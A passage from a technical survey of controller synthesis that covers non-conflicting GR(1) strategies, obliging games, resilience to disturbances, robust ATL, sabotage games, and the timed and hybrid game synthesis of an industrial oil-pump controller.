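Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested the tool slugs on a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows except at a passage in the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. The first robot could wait for the second to clear the passage each time. Instead, slugs computed a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has gone to the upper row, then moves to the lower left corner, one of the second robot's targets, and stays there forever.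 If the second robot does not set off at once, the first parks in the passage.

The controller usually cannot guarantee the assumption as well as the goal, since the crew may stay away whatever the controller does. It can only be responsible for not keeping the crew away. Majumdar and colleagues therefore require a *non-conflicting* strategy. At every moment of every play that follows the strategy, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that fulfils all its assumptions.

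For a single assumption A, this condition is ∀□∃◇A on the controlled system. It is the nonblocking condition with A, the environment's task, in place of home, so the controller must always leave the crew a way back to the machines. No condition on single runs can express this, just as none can distinguish Gordon's two machines, which differ only in their options. The requirement therefore can't be added as another clause in the GR(1) formula, and the algorithm has to change.

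### Obliging games

A general solution uses *obliging games*, which Chatterjee, Horn and Löding introduced in 2010. In these games, the agent must guarantee a *strong* condition against every opponent and always leave the opponent able to cooperate so that a *weak* condition holds too. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, proved that supervisory control of plants that run forever is a game of this type. The strong condition is that the goals hold if the assumptions do, and the weak condition is that the assumptions hold.

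To solve the game, they turn it into an ordinary one with two copies of the state graph. In the upper copy, the supervisor chooses a set of events to allow, which must include all the uncontrollable ones, and the plant picks an event from the set. The new game also lets the plant hand this choice to the supervisor, in which case the play passes through the lower copy. If the plant hands over every choice from some point on, the supervisor has to produce a run in which both conditions hold.

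In the factory, it is as if the crew could ask the supervisor at any time to show them how they are supposed to get there. A supervisor that has permanently parked the robot in the aisle cannot do so and loses the enlarged game. A winning supervisor has both a strategy that guarantees the strong condition and a route by which the plant can fulfil its assumptions. In Majumdar and Schmuck's three-state example, one extra bit of memory is enough to combine the two. The bit records whether the plant's last move followed the route. If it did, the supervisor keeps the next step of the route open.

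This method handles much more general conditions than GR(1), but it takes a lot of computation. The supervisor can choose any subset of the controllable events, which gives it 16 choices per state in the small factory. Even with one assumption and one goal, the bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) significantly improves the earlier bounds on solution time and strategy size for a broad class of conditions.

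### A direct algorithm for GR(1)

For GR(1), Majumdar and colleagues avoid the enlarged game by adding a fourth fixed point:

νZ.μY.νX.μW.((G ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Z) ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Y ∨ (¬A ∧ ∃○W ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○(W ∨ (X ∧ ¬A))))

Only the condition for waiting changes. The agent may still wait while A is false, but ∃○W now requires that some next move, by either side, leads closer to a way out. The algorithm builds W outwards from the goal and from states where the agent can force progress, so every waiting state has a finite path to the goal or to one of those states. If a robot has blocked the aisle for ever, no such path exists, so the state is excluded from the winning region.

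The path leads towards the agent's goal, which may not involve the environment's task. The algorithm therefore checks whether any play could reach all the goals infinitely often without fulfilling some assumption, and if so, adds that assumption to the goals. This does not make the specification harder to satisfy, because the agent has to reach its goals only in plays where all the assumptions hold.

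The extra fixed point does not raise the theoretical complexity. Evaluating *d* alternating fixed points takes about *n* to the power *d*/2 steps, with the exponent rounded up, so three and four fixed points both take about *n*² steps. In practice, the new algorithm was slower and produced much larger strategies.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Environmentally friendly algorithm |
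|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy from the standard algorithm in this table blocks the other robot. Blocking takes few states because nothing happens afterwards, so an engineer who prefers the smallest controller would pick the wrong one. When Majumdar and colleagues let the second robot jump over the first, making blocking impossible, most of the difference in size disappeared. In the 3 × 20 maze, the strategies had 3,926 and 6,000 states.

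A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment some way to do its part, but the environment may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a second robot that must return to the lower left corner to recharge before going to the upper right. If the model omits the battery, the controller may leave only the direct route open. Similarly, a factory controller might keep the aisle clear for a repair crew but block the door to the spare-parts store.

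### Larger factories

A plant with many machines has too many states to build in full. In *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025) work on a few components at a time. Their algorithm combines two components and removes states from which the pair cannot meet its share of the goal. It then merges states whose differences do not matter to the rest of the plant, and puts the smaller result back among the components. When only one group is left, an ordinary GR(1) solver solves it. In their worked example, the largest system to solve has 5 states instead of 22.

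The intermediate steps remove only states from which no controller can achieve the goal. They don't choose a strategy yet, because GR(1) goals may have no maximally permissive controller. For example, if a controller may delay its goal any finite number of times but not forever, then for every valid controller there is another that allows one more delay. Choosing a strategy early could rule out the only one that works with the remaining components.

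Gagliardi and colleagues tested the method on 530 problem instances from ten families, with 8 GB of memory and a 30-minute limit. It solved 269, against 237 for the same solver applied to the whole plant at once. In four families, it solved instances with at least a thousand times as many potential states as the largest the whole-plant method could solve. On a travel-agency problem it solved 71 instances, compared with 50 for the whole-plant method, but on air-traffic control it solved only 35, compared with 56.

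The family most similar to the small factory is a transfer line, in which machines and buffers lead to a testing unit that sends rejected pieces back to the start. The compositional method solved 29 of these instances and the whole-plant method solved 30. The compositional algorithm combined components starting from the front of the line, but the goal concerned only the testing unit at the end, so it could remove nothing until late. Gagliardi and colleagues expect that starting from the testing unit would work better.

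The method accepts any controller under which every infinite run satisfies the GR(1) implication, so a controller can win by breaking an assumption on the left-hand side. An engineer who uses the method should therefore check ∀□∃◇Aᵢ on the finished system for each assumption Aᵢ, which is an ordinary model-checking problem and much easier than synthesis.

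## Fetching water with a jug that may break: counting the disturbances a strategy survives

A saboteur who breaks machine M2 on every attempt can keep the factory away from home for ever, whereas ordinary wear and tear will not. Neither the train game nor the factory model can express a fault that is possible but rare. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) explains why such faults are hard to model. If the environment controls them, it can cause them at will and defeat the controller. If the engineer leaves them out, the synthesis algorithm may return a fragile strategy even when a sturdier one exists. A realistic model of when faults occur would avoid both problems, but it is hard to build for rare events and makes the game much larger.

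In their example, a father repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water from a well in a clay jug. She can go herself or send one of her two brothers, Bob or Charlie, and the result is the same if all goes well. If Alice goes, nothing can go wrong. If she sends Bob, their father may get angry that she did not go herself, which must not happen infinitely often. If she sends Charlie, he may drop the jug, which must not happen even once. Sending Bob therefore survives any finite number of disturbances, while sending Charlie survives none.

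### Disturbance edges

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada extended the ordinary game with *disturbance edges*. Each edge leads from a state where the agent moves to a state where the system may end up if that move fails. Neither side chooses when this happens, and the model contains no probability or frequency for it. Dallal and his co-authors call these events *unmodelled intermittent disturbances*, although only their timing is unmodelled, since the engineer still has to list what can go wrong in each state.

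The *resilience* of a state measures how many disturbances the agent can survive from there if it plays as well as possible and the disturbances come at the worst moments. The symbol ω stands for the first infinite number.

| Resilience | What the agent can survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | It cannot guarantee a win even without disturbances |
| *k* = 1, 2, 3, … | Up to *k* − 1 disturbances, but not *k* |
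| ω | Any finite number, but not infinitely many |
| ω + 1 | Infinitely many |

A state in the ordinary winning region has a resilience of at least 1. An *optimally resilient* strategy achieves the highest possible resilience from every state.

### Computing resilience on six states

Suppose Alice has to bring water home again and again, and may not come home without any. She has a small tin can, a bucket and two clay jugs. The winning condition is that she returns to H repeatedly.

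| State | Alice's moves | Possible disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| H: at home with water | make a trip with the tin can (back to H), take the bucket (B) or take the jugs (J2) | none |
| B: carrying the bucket | walk home (H) | she spills the water and has to refill (stays in B) |
| J2: carrying one jug, with a spare at the well | walk home (H) | the jug breaks (W) |
| W: at the well with the last jug | wait (W) or set off (J1) | none |
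| J1: carrying the last jug | walk home (H) | the jug breaks (X) |
| X: at the well with nothing to carry water in | none (stays in X) | none |

Without disturbances, Alice wins from every state except X, and an ordinary solver might well return a strategy that uses the jugs every day. The algorithm of Neider and his co-authors separates the states as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary game and give the value 0 to every state from which the agent cannot win.
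2. *Disturbance update*: if a disturbance edge leads from a state without a value to a state of value *k*, give the first state the value *k* + 1.
3. *Risk update*: give a state the value *k* if the agent cannot win from there while avoiding all states of value *k* or less. If several values of *k* qualify, take the smallest.
4. Repeat the two updates until nothing changes.

| Step | New value | Reason |
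|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | X = 0 | Alice can never get home |
| Disturbance update | J1 = 1 | If the jug breaks, she is in X |
| Risk update | W = 1 | She can avoid J1 only by waiting for ever, and then she never gets home |
| Disturbance update | J2 = 2 | If the jug breaks, she is in W |
| Risk update | none | From H and B she can keep returning home without entering any state that has a value |

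Another disturbance update also changes nothing, so H and B have infinite resilience, either ω or ω + 1. To determine which, the algorithm solves a *rigged game*, in which the environment decides before each of the agent's moves whether to disturb it. From B, the environment can make Alice spill the water every time, so B has resilience ω. From H, Alice can use the tin can forever, so H has resilience ω + 1.

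The algorithm needs the risk update because of states like W. Dallal and his co-authors had solved only safety games, where the agent wins by staying out of bad states and can therefore avoid harmful disturbance edges. At W, Alice can avoid J1 only by never coming home, so she has to take the risk. In games where the environment also has moves, the same update gives a value to states from which the environment can force the play into a risky state.

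The overhead is polynomial because the finite values have no gaps. A state gets the value *k* + 1 only if some disturbance edge leads to a state of value *k*, so with *n* states every finite value is below *n*. Values never change once assigned, and they therefore settle after at most 2*n* updates. The computation solves a number of ordinary games proportional to *n*, plus the rigged game, which has at most twice as many states. For repeated return, this takes about *n*³ steps with the *n*² algorithm of Chatterjee and Henzinger. The strategy in this case needs no memory, like the ordinary winning strategy.

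The algorithm assumes that the winner of a play does not depend on how the play began. This holds when the goal is to return home repeatedly, but not when the goal is a single visit, which may already have happened. Neider and colleagues handle such conditions by adding memory to the game, and one bit is enough for a single visit.

### What the number leaves out

The only strategy that achieves ω + 1 at H uses the tin can on every trip, so the most resilient way to fetch water may also bring back the least. This resembles the train that stays safe by never asking to cross. Neider and his co-authors leave the trade-off between resilience and the quality of the result as an open problem. They also note that a second disturbance may repair the damage from the first. If a passer-by might lend Alice a jug at the well, X would be better than a state where no such help is possible, but both have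 the value 0.

The same value ω can also cover large differences in how often disturbances must occur to stop the agent. To keep Alice away from home, something must make her spill the bucket at every step. If refilling took nine more steps, one disturbance every ten steps would be enough, yet B would still have the value ω. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) measure this frequency in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*. They extend the theory to games with chance, where the agent must succeed with at least a given probability, and define the *breaking point* of a strategy as the smallest number of disturbances that pushes the probability below that level. In their main illustration, a drone can reach its target along a line of trees or by a path farther from them. Both paths work perfectly in still air, but the drone can withstand a gust only on the second.

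When the model includes chance, disturbances can be counted in the worst case or on average. In one example from Grover and his co-authors, the agent must reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. A single disturbance never breaks the strategy, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But an opponent who always disturbs the first state, and disturbs a later one with probability 0.2, breaks it with only 1.1 disturbances on average. They recommend the worst-case count for robustness guarantees, because an average can hide rare situations in which a few disturbances are enough. The worst-case count is harder to compute: for a given strategy without memory, the expected breaking point takes polynomial time, while their general algorithm for the worst case needs polynomial space. Both methods count all disturbances equally, so a light gust counts as much as a failed rotor.

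### Programs that call themselves

A program that calls itself keeps a stack of unfinished calls, and the stack can grow without limit, so the game graph is infinite. A disturbance could be an exception, an error that interrupts the program's normal course. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, ask how many exceptions such a program can tolerate while staying out of bad states.

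The value ω cannot occur in these games. A program that enters a bad state does so after only finitely many exceptions, so a strategy that survives every finite number of exceptions also survives infinitely many.

The finite values no longer have an upper limit. In one example the value equals the height of the stack, so the step-by-step algorithm above might never stop. The paper instead proves a limit on the starting state's value, if that value is finite, and then searches all values up to the limit. The limit is doubly exponential in the size of the program's description, and the search takes triply exponential time. If the stack has only one kind of symbol, making it a counter, finding the value is PSPACE-complete. The overhead, which was harmless on a finite graph, can become very large on an infinite one.

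### When an assumption fails a little

Resilience counts individual faults, while another line of work grades how badly the environment has broken an assumption. The factory controller could block its repair crew and still meet its specification, because the specification required nothing once the assumption was false. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022) point out in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* that this holds however small the violation is. If the assumption is that the crew is always on call, and the crew misses one shift, the controller may leave the machines broken for good.

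Tabuada and Neider addressed this with a logic in which "always *p*" can have five truth values instead of two. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) applies the idea to ATL, where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ gives the highest value the agent can force. For the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□home, the values rank several kinds of return.

| Truth value | What the agent can ensure |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It is always at home |
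| 0111 | From some moment on, it is always at home |
| 0011 | It is at home infinitely often (repeated return) |
| 0001 | It is at home at least once |
| 0000 | None of these |

Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are degrees of false. An implication has the value 1111 if its conclusion's value is at least as high as its assumption's. Otherwise it has the conclusion's value.

Murano and colleagues apply this to an electricity grid whose operators promise stability as long as every consumer stays within an agreed limit. In ordinary ATL, if one consumer exceeds the limit even once, the operators no longer have to guarantee anything. In robust ATL, if consumers exceed the limit only finitely often, the grid may be unstable only finitely often. If all consumers are within the limit infinitely often, the grid must be stable infinitely often.

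Checking a robust ATL formula takes polynomial time, as in ordinary ATL. To test whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□home has at least a given value, the algorithm solves one standard game on the same graph. For the value 0011 this is a Büchi game, so robust ATL can express repeated return, which plain ATL cannot. Robustness doesn't raise the complexity class, but it can increase the running time. The best running time given earlier for a Büchi game is *n*², while plain ATL needs only a linear pass through the graph for each operator.

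"Small" here can mean one violation or a million, because the value 0111 covers both. If a consumer exceeded the limit for a minute and the grid then failed for a year, the robust formula would still be fully true. The formula guarantees that the operators eventually restore stability for good, but it sets no deadline.

A strategy that guarantees a value in the worst case also need not do better when the environment plays badly. For example, the agent may be able to force only one visit home, but a mistake by the environment may make repeated return possible. With an *adaptive* strategy, as Nayak and colleagues define it, the agent notices such mistakes and then aims for the higher value. A *strongly adaptive* strategy also gives the environment as many chances as possible to make mistakes, but such a strategy does not always exist. Computing either kind takes doubly exponential time, as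 does ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic.

### Damage that lasts

When Alice spills a bucket, she loses some time but still has the same options. Other damage removes options for good. In a *sabotage game*, proposed by the logician Johan van Benthem, a runner tries to reach a goal in a graph. After each move along an edge, a demon permanently deletes one edge of its choice. Gierasimczuk and Thoft (2026), in *Strategies in Sabotage Games*, compare this to travelling from Amsterdam to Copenhagen as train connections disappear.

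Gierasimczuk and Thoft prove that if there is a single goal and at most one edge between any two places, the runner can win only from the goal or from one step away. If the runner starts farther away, the demon waits until the runner is next to the goal, deletes the connecting edge, and repeats this whenever the runner finds another approach. The runner can win from farther away only if there are parallel edges or more than one goal.

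Consider a runner at *a* and two homes, *h*₁ and *h*₂, with seven edges:

- *a* → *b*
- *b* → *c* and *b* → *d*
- *c* → *h*₁ and *c* → *h*₂
- *d* → *h*₁ and *d* → *h*₂

The runner moves to *b*, and the demon deletes an edge. If that edge leads to or from *c*, the runner goes to *d*. Otherwise, the runner goes to *c*. Either way, both edges from there to the homes are intact. The demon can delete only one of them, and the runner takes the other.

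The right move at *b* depends on which edge is missing, so to get an ordinary game, we must include the set of remaining edges in the state along with the runner's position. The example has 6 positions and 2⁷ = 128 sets of edges, which makes 768 states, or 1,536 if we also record whose turn it is. Each additional edge doubles the number. The backward computation from the train game works unchanged on the larger graph of these states.

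Deciding who wins a sabotage game is complete for polynomial space. The graph of game positions is exponentially large, but every play ends by the time the demon has deleted every edge, so an algorithm can explore one line of play at a time without storing the whole graph. According to *Quantitative Games under Failures* (2015), the version in which both sides cooperate is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, a much easier class. Checking forced return is therefore provably harder here than checking cooperative return.

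The problem becomes much easier to solve when the amount of damage is limited. Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2023), in *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security*, study an intruder who disables routers while a user tries to get a message through. If the intruder can disable any number of routers, the problem is again complete for polynomial space. If the number has a fixed limit and the user can see which routers have failed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A network of 100 routers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of failed routers, but only 5,051 of them contain two routers or fewer. An engineer who can justify a limit of two can get an exact answer in a reasonable time, but the guarantee no longer holds if a third router fails.

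Gierasimczuk and Thoft include the remaining edges in the state, so the formula for "the runner can win" is just ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩◇home. In the older *sabotage modal logic*, that formula grows with the number of edges and changes with the order of moves. ATL can also express how quickly the demon can make the goal unreachable. In one of their graphs, deleting two edges would cut off a runner who stayed at the start, but the runner leaves before the demon has deleted both, and the demon then needs at least three rounds.

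In the classical sabotage game, the runner cannot return home infinitely often, because it eventually has no edges left. Gierasimczuk and Thoft therefore also define an *angelic* version, in which a third player, the builder, adds a missing edge after each deletion. Plays can then go on forever, so one can ask whether the runner and the builder together can force infinitely many visits home.

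## An industrial oil pump: a game with clocks and continuous quantities

In the games so far, play jumps from one state to the next. In an oil tank, however, the level changes continuously, and a controller's options depend on when it acts. Cassez, Jessen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, built a controller for such a system, which the German company HYDAC Electronics had supplied as a test case.

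A machine draws oil under pressure from an accumulator, a tank that also contains a fixed amount of gas, and a pump refills the tank. The oil volume must stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres. A lower level is better within that range, because more oil compresses the gas further, which uses energy and wears out the equipment. The pump delivers 2.2 litres per second when it is on. After it is switched on or off, it cannot be switched again for two seconds. The machine repeats a 20-second cycle and draws oil during five periods in each cycle.

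| Seconds | Rate (l/s) | Oil drawn (l) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 8–10 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10–12 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 14–16 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 16–18 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The machine uses 14.2 litres per cycle, so the pump has to run for about 6.5 seconds. Between seconds 10 and 12 the tank loses oil even with the pump on, so the controller must store some beforehand. While the machine draws oil, the rate can differ from the table by up to 0.1 l/s in either direction. It draws for ten seconds per cycle, so the volume at the end of the cycle is uncertain by ±1.0 litre.

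### An interval to come back to

A controller that switches the pump at the same times in every cycle can replace exactly 14.2 litres, but it cannot correct for noise. If the machine always draws slightly too much, the volume in the tank drops by another litre each cycle until it is below the limit. The controller therefore needs to measure the volume. Cassez and his co-authors designed one that measures it once, at the start of each cycle, and then uses the switching times stored for that volume.

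To guarantee that this works for ever, they look for an interval I₁ = [V₁, V₂] of starting volumes that is *m-stable* for some margin *m*. This means that from every volume in I₁, the controller has a strategy that, whatever the noise, keeps the volume between 5 and 25 litres throughout the cycle and ends the cycle inside I₂ = [V₁ + *m*, V₂ − *m*]. Since I₂ lies inside I₁, the controller can repeat this every cycle.

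This is a recoverability property. If home means "a cycle is starting and the volume is in I₁", the controller always returns home within 20 seconds. A proof for one cycle covers all later ones, because I₁ is contained in its own controllable predecessor when a whole cycle counts as one step. The margin *m* allows for small errors that the game leaves out, since a cycle that misses I₂ by less than *m* still ends in I₁.

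Volumes outside I₁ may be recoverable too. From 24 litres, for example, the controller can leave the pump off for a cycle and end near 9.8 litres. Cassez and his co-authors want a low oil level, so they choose the *m*-stable interval with the lowest mean volume in the worst case.

### Games with clocks

Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis (1995), in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers*, showed how to build real-time controllers by solving games on *timed automata*. A timed automaton is a finite graph with *clocks*, variables that all grow at rate 1 and that transitions can reset to zero. Conditions on the clocks determine when a transition is possible and how long play may stay in a location. One clock is enough for the pump's two-second rule, because each switch can require the clock to be at least 2 and then reset it.

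In *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, Cassez, Larsen and colleagues describe how such a game proceeds. In each round, the agent proposes a delay and a move. The environment either lets this happen or makes its own move before the delay is over. A state therefore belongs to Pre(*a*, *S*) if the agent has a delay and a move that lead into *S*, and every move the environment could make during the delay also leads into *S*.

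Suppose that in some location the agent can go home once clock *x* has reached 2, but the environment can send it to a dead end while *x* is below 1. The agent can guarantee its return only if it arrives with *x* ≥ 1, in which case it just has to wait. This location has infinitely many winning states, but the condition *x* ≥ 1 describes them all.

The paper's main example is a juggler who keeps two plates spinning on sticks while a mosquito repeatedly lands on them. Each landing shortens the time a plate stays stable. UPPAAL-TIGA, a solver for timed games from Aalborg University, finds a winning strategy for the juggler if the mosquito stays away for at least two seconds after each landing, but no winning strategy exists if it can return after one second. The two cases have the same graph of possible moves and differ only in a number in a clock condition.

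The backward computation stops after finitely many rounds even though clocks have infinitely many values. The automaton compares clocks only with whole numbers, so what can happen next depends on each clock's whole part, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts, which determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. States that agree on all three form a *region*. Once a clock passes the largest number in any condition, its exact value no longer matters. A single clock that the automaton compares only with 0, 1 and 2 has six regions: the three numbers themselves, the two gaps between them, and everything above 2.

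The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and deciding who can win a reachability or safety game with clocks is EXPTIME-complete. Solvers reduce the work by using clock conditions that cover many regions at once.

Exact time also allows strategies that no computer could carry out. *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin, 2002) gives a game in which the controller must pause in every round but keep the total length of its pauses below a fixed limit. It can win by making each pause half as long as the one before. A controller that acts at regular intervals loses this game, however short the interval. The pump's two-second rule excludes strategies that rely on ever-shorter pauses.

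### Why an oil level is harder than a clock

The oil level rises and falls at rates that depend on the pump and the machine. A game with such variables is a *hybrid game*. It is *rectangular* if, in each location, every variable's rate of change lies between constant bounds. The oil level meets this condition, for example rising at 0.9 to 1.1 l/s when the pump is on and the machine draws 1.2 l/s.

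A rectangular game is *initialised* if it resets a variable whenever it changes the bounds on that variable's rate. *Rectangular hybrid games* (Henzinger, Horowitz and Majumdar, 1999) showed how to compute the winning states and strategies in initialised games for any objective written as a formula in linear temporal logic. The computation time grows exponentially with the size of the game and doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

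The resets make it possible to replace variables with clocks. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (Dima, Hammami and colleagues, 2024) does this for games in which every rate is an exact constant. For example, if a variable rises from 0 at 3 units per second and a move is allowed when it reaches 6, the variable can be replaced with a clock that starts at 0, and the move is allowed when the clock reaches 2 seconds. The method divides the numbers in the conditions by the rates, turns the game into a timed game in three stages, and translates a winning strategy back to the original game. Engineers can therefore use existing solvers for timed games.

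The pump game is not initialised, because the oil stays in the tank when the pump starts and the rate changes. In games without resets, a variable can keep its value when its rate changes, and this is enough to do arithmetic. For example, if *x* starts at *v* and falls to zero at rate 1 while *y* rises from zero at rate 2, then *y* ends at 2*v*. To use that value in the next step, *y* must change its rate and keep its value, which the initialised condition forbids.

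The value 1/2ⁿ can represent a counter that shows *n*. Doubling the value subtracts one from the counter, and halving it adds one. Two counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any computer program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever reach a given instruction. An algorithm that solved all rectangular games could decide this, so no such algorithm exists.

The answer also depends on when the controller may act. Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin compare four versions of the problem of keeping a system out of unsafe states. The table shows for which systems an algorithm can always decide whether a controller exists.

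| When the controller may act | Timed | Initialised rectangular | All rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, under conditions given in the model | yes | yes | no |
| At any time, under conditions it may choose | yes | no | no |
| At regular intervals of a given length | yes | yes | yes |
| At regular intervals of a length still to be found | no | no | no |

The result in the last row was new, and its proof uses counters again. If a controller acts every 1/*b* seconds, the difference between two clocks can store any whole number up to *b*. If *b* is not fixed in advance, the counters have no fixed limit.

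For intervals of a given length, *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata* (Henzinger and Kopke, 1999) gives an exponential-time algorithm and proves that no fundamentally faster one exists. It also shows that rectangular systems are a maximal class for which the problem is solvable. *Minkowski games* (2016) notes that the problem becomes undecidable for *linear* hybrid automata, whose conditions can relate several variables to one another.

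An algorithm can thus in principle decide whether a controller that switches the pump on a fixed time grid can keep the volume safe. This result does not cover keeping the mean volume low, because the model then needs a variable for the accumulated volume. That variable grows at a rate equal to the current volume, which rectangular games cannot express. Rates that depend on the current state are normal in mechanics, and *differential games*, the subject of the next section, allow them. According to *Timed Controller Synthesis*, a longer account of the case by Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, no tool could synthesize a controller for the full hybrid model of the pump.

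### Three simplifications

The team therefore gave UPPAAL-TIGA a simpler game that covers only one cycle, which is enough because of the stable interval. The game divides time into steps of one second or half a second and volume into steps of 0.1 litres. It also replaces the changing consumption rate with a check on how much noise could have accumulated.

This check addresses a problem caused by UPPAAL-TIGA's assumption that both sides see the complete state of the game. If noise changed the volume in the model, the solver could produce a strategy that reacts to every fluctuation, but the real controller measures the volume only once per cycle. The model therefore tracks the *ideal* volume, which is what the tank would contain without noise. The controller can calculate this volume from the starting volume, the time and its own switching, so it gives the controller no information about the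 noise.

The environment may instead end the game in a losing state whenever noise could have pushed the real volume outside the range from 5 to 25 litres. By second 12, for example, the machine has drawn oil for six seconds, so the real volume may differ from the ideal one by 0.6 litres. The controller therefore loses if the ideal volume is below 5.6 litres. At the end of the cycle, the ideal volume must be at least 1.0 litre inside both ends of I₂. In effect, the model tracks an interval of possible volumes, which is a simple case of the belief sets used in a later section for a robot with limited sensing.

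The time and volume steps are riskier because the grid restricts the environment as well as the controller. The model contains no events between grid points. If the grid restricted only the controller, every strategy that wins the simplified game would also win the real one. According to the longer account, the simplified game is instead neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the real one. A winning strategy for it therefore does not by itself prove anything about the pump. The margin *m* is meant to cover the difference, but a separate verification must show that it does.

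### What the solver found

For a given starting volume and target interval, UPPAAL-TIGA can decide whether the controller can finish the cycle in the target while keeping the accumulated volume within a given bound. A binary search on this bound then finds the lowest accumulated volume the controller can guarantee. The team repeated this for different intervals, allowing at most two pump activations per cycle, and simulated the resulting controllers.

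| Time step (s) | Margin *m* (l) | Stable interval (l) | Different strategies | Worst-case mean volume (l) | Mean volume in simulation (l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | [5.1, 10] | 10 | 8.45 | 7.56 |
| 1 | 0.3 | [5.1, 9.8] | 10 | 8.35 | 7.56 |
| 1 | 0.2 | [5.1, 9.6] | 9 | 8.25 | 7.59 |
| 1 | 0.1 | [5.1, 9.4] | 9 | 8.2 | 7.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | [5.1, 8.9] | 14 | 8.05 | 7.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | [5.1, 8.7] | 14 | 7.95 | 7.57 |
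| 0.5 | 0.2 | [5.1, 8.5] | 11 | 7.95 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | [5.1, 8.3] | 11 | 7.95 | 7.44 |

In the first row, the interval contains 50 possible starting volumes, but many share the same switching times, so the controller needs only 10 strategies.

Noise, the margin and the grid approximation together account for the widths of all eight intervals. Noise spreads the final volume over 2.0 litres, and the margin adds *m* at each end. If the pump can run only for whole seconds, the controller can adjust the amount of oil only in steps of 2.2 litres. With volumes in steps of 0.1 litres, the target must then be another 2.1 litres wide to be reachable from every starting volume, so this grid adds slightly more width than the noise. For *m* = 0.4, the total is 2.0 + 0.8 + 2.1 = 4.9 litres, the width of [5.1, 10]. With half-second steps, the grid term falls to 1.0 and the total to 3.8 litres, the width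 of [5.1, 8.9].

A small drawback of the narrower interval, [5.1, 8.9], is that it excludes the tank's initial volume of 10 litres, so the controller needs an extra rule for the first cycle. Running the pump for five seconds would bring the volume to 6.8 litres, give or take one litre.

### Testing the controller against the real dynamics

Cassez, Jessen and their co-authors checked the controller with half-second steps and *m* = 0.4 using PHAVer, a verification tool for hybrid systems that works with continuous time. They allowed for simultaneous errors of 0.1 l/s in the consumption rate, 0.06 litres in the measured volume and 0.01 seconds in each switching time. Because of the measurement error, neighbouring strategies must overlap. A true volume of 5.65 litres may give a reading of 5.6 or 5.7, and the strategy for either reading has to work.

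All 14 strategies passed. The volume never fell below 4.97 litres, and each cycle ended between 5.34 and 8.70 litres, inside the stable interval [5.1, 8.9]. Some cycles ended outside the target I₂ = [5.5, 8.5] by up to 0.19 litres, so the controller needed about half of its margin. Switching and measurement errors explain most of this excess. Four switches that are each off by 0.01 seconds can shift the volume by 0.088 litres, and measurement error brings the total to about 0.15 litres. A margin of 0.1 litres would therefore be too small, although the solver accepts it and the resulting controller has the lowest mean volume in the table.

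HYDAC already had two controllers. The *bang-bang* controller turns the pump on when the volume falls to a lower threshold and off when it rises to an upper one. PHAVer proved it safe with thresholds of 5.76 and 25.04 litres, but this controller keeps far more oil in the tank than necessary. HYDAC's engineers wrote the second, "smart" controller, a 400-line C program that samples the pressure every 10 milliseconds and computes the switching times for the next cycle.

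The smart controller was too complicated for PHAVer, so the team analysed a simplified version with the fixed switching times that the program converges to when there is no noise. With these times, the pump runs for 6.45 seconds per cycle, almost exactly as long as needed. With noise, the volume can leave the safe range after four cycles, because fixed times cannot correct an error that grows by up to a litre per cycle. The full program takes new measurements, so this does not prove it unsafe, but nobody had been able to prove it safe either.

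In simulations of ten cycles with random noise, the smart controller never left the safe range. The simulations were less useful for testing safety than for comparing oil levels, because random fluctuations mostly cancel out, while an adversary can push them all in the same direction. The mean volume was 13.45 litres for the bang-bang controller, 11.16 for the smart one and 7.44 for the best synthesised one. The synthesised controller's mean was 45 per cent lower than the bang-bang controller's and 33 per cent lower than the smart controller's.

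### Solving the game without a time grid

Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012), in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*, removed the time grid by writing the one-cycle game as a single formula. With *L* and *U* as the ends of the stable interval, it reads:

for every starting volume in [*L*, *U*] there are switching times such that, for all noise, the volume stays in [5.1, 24.9] and ends in [*L* + 0.2, *U* − 0.2]

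The 0.2 litres cover errors in measurement and timing, as the margin did before. *Quantifier elimination* is a method for rewriting such a formula without "for every" and "there are". Here it leaves three conditions:

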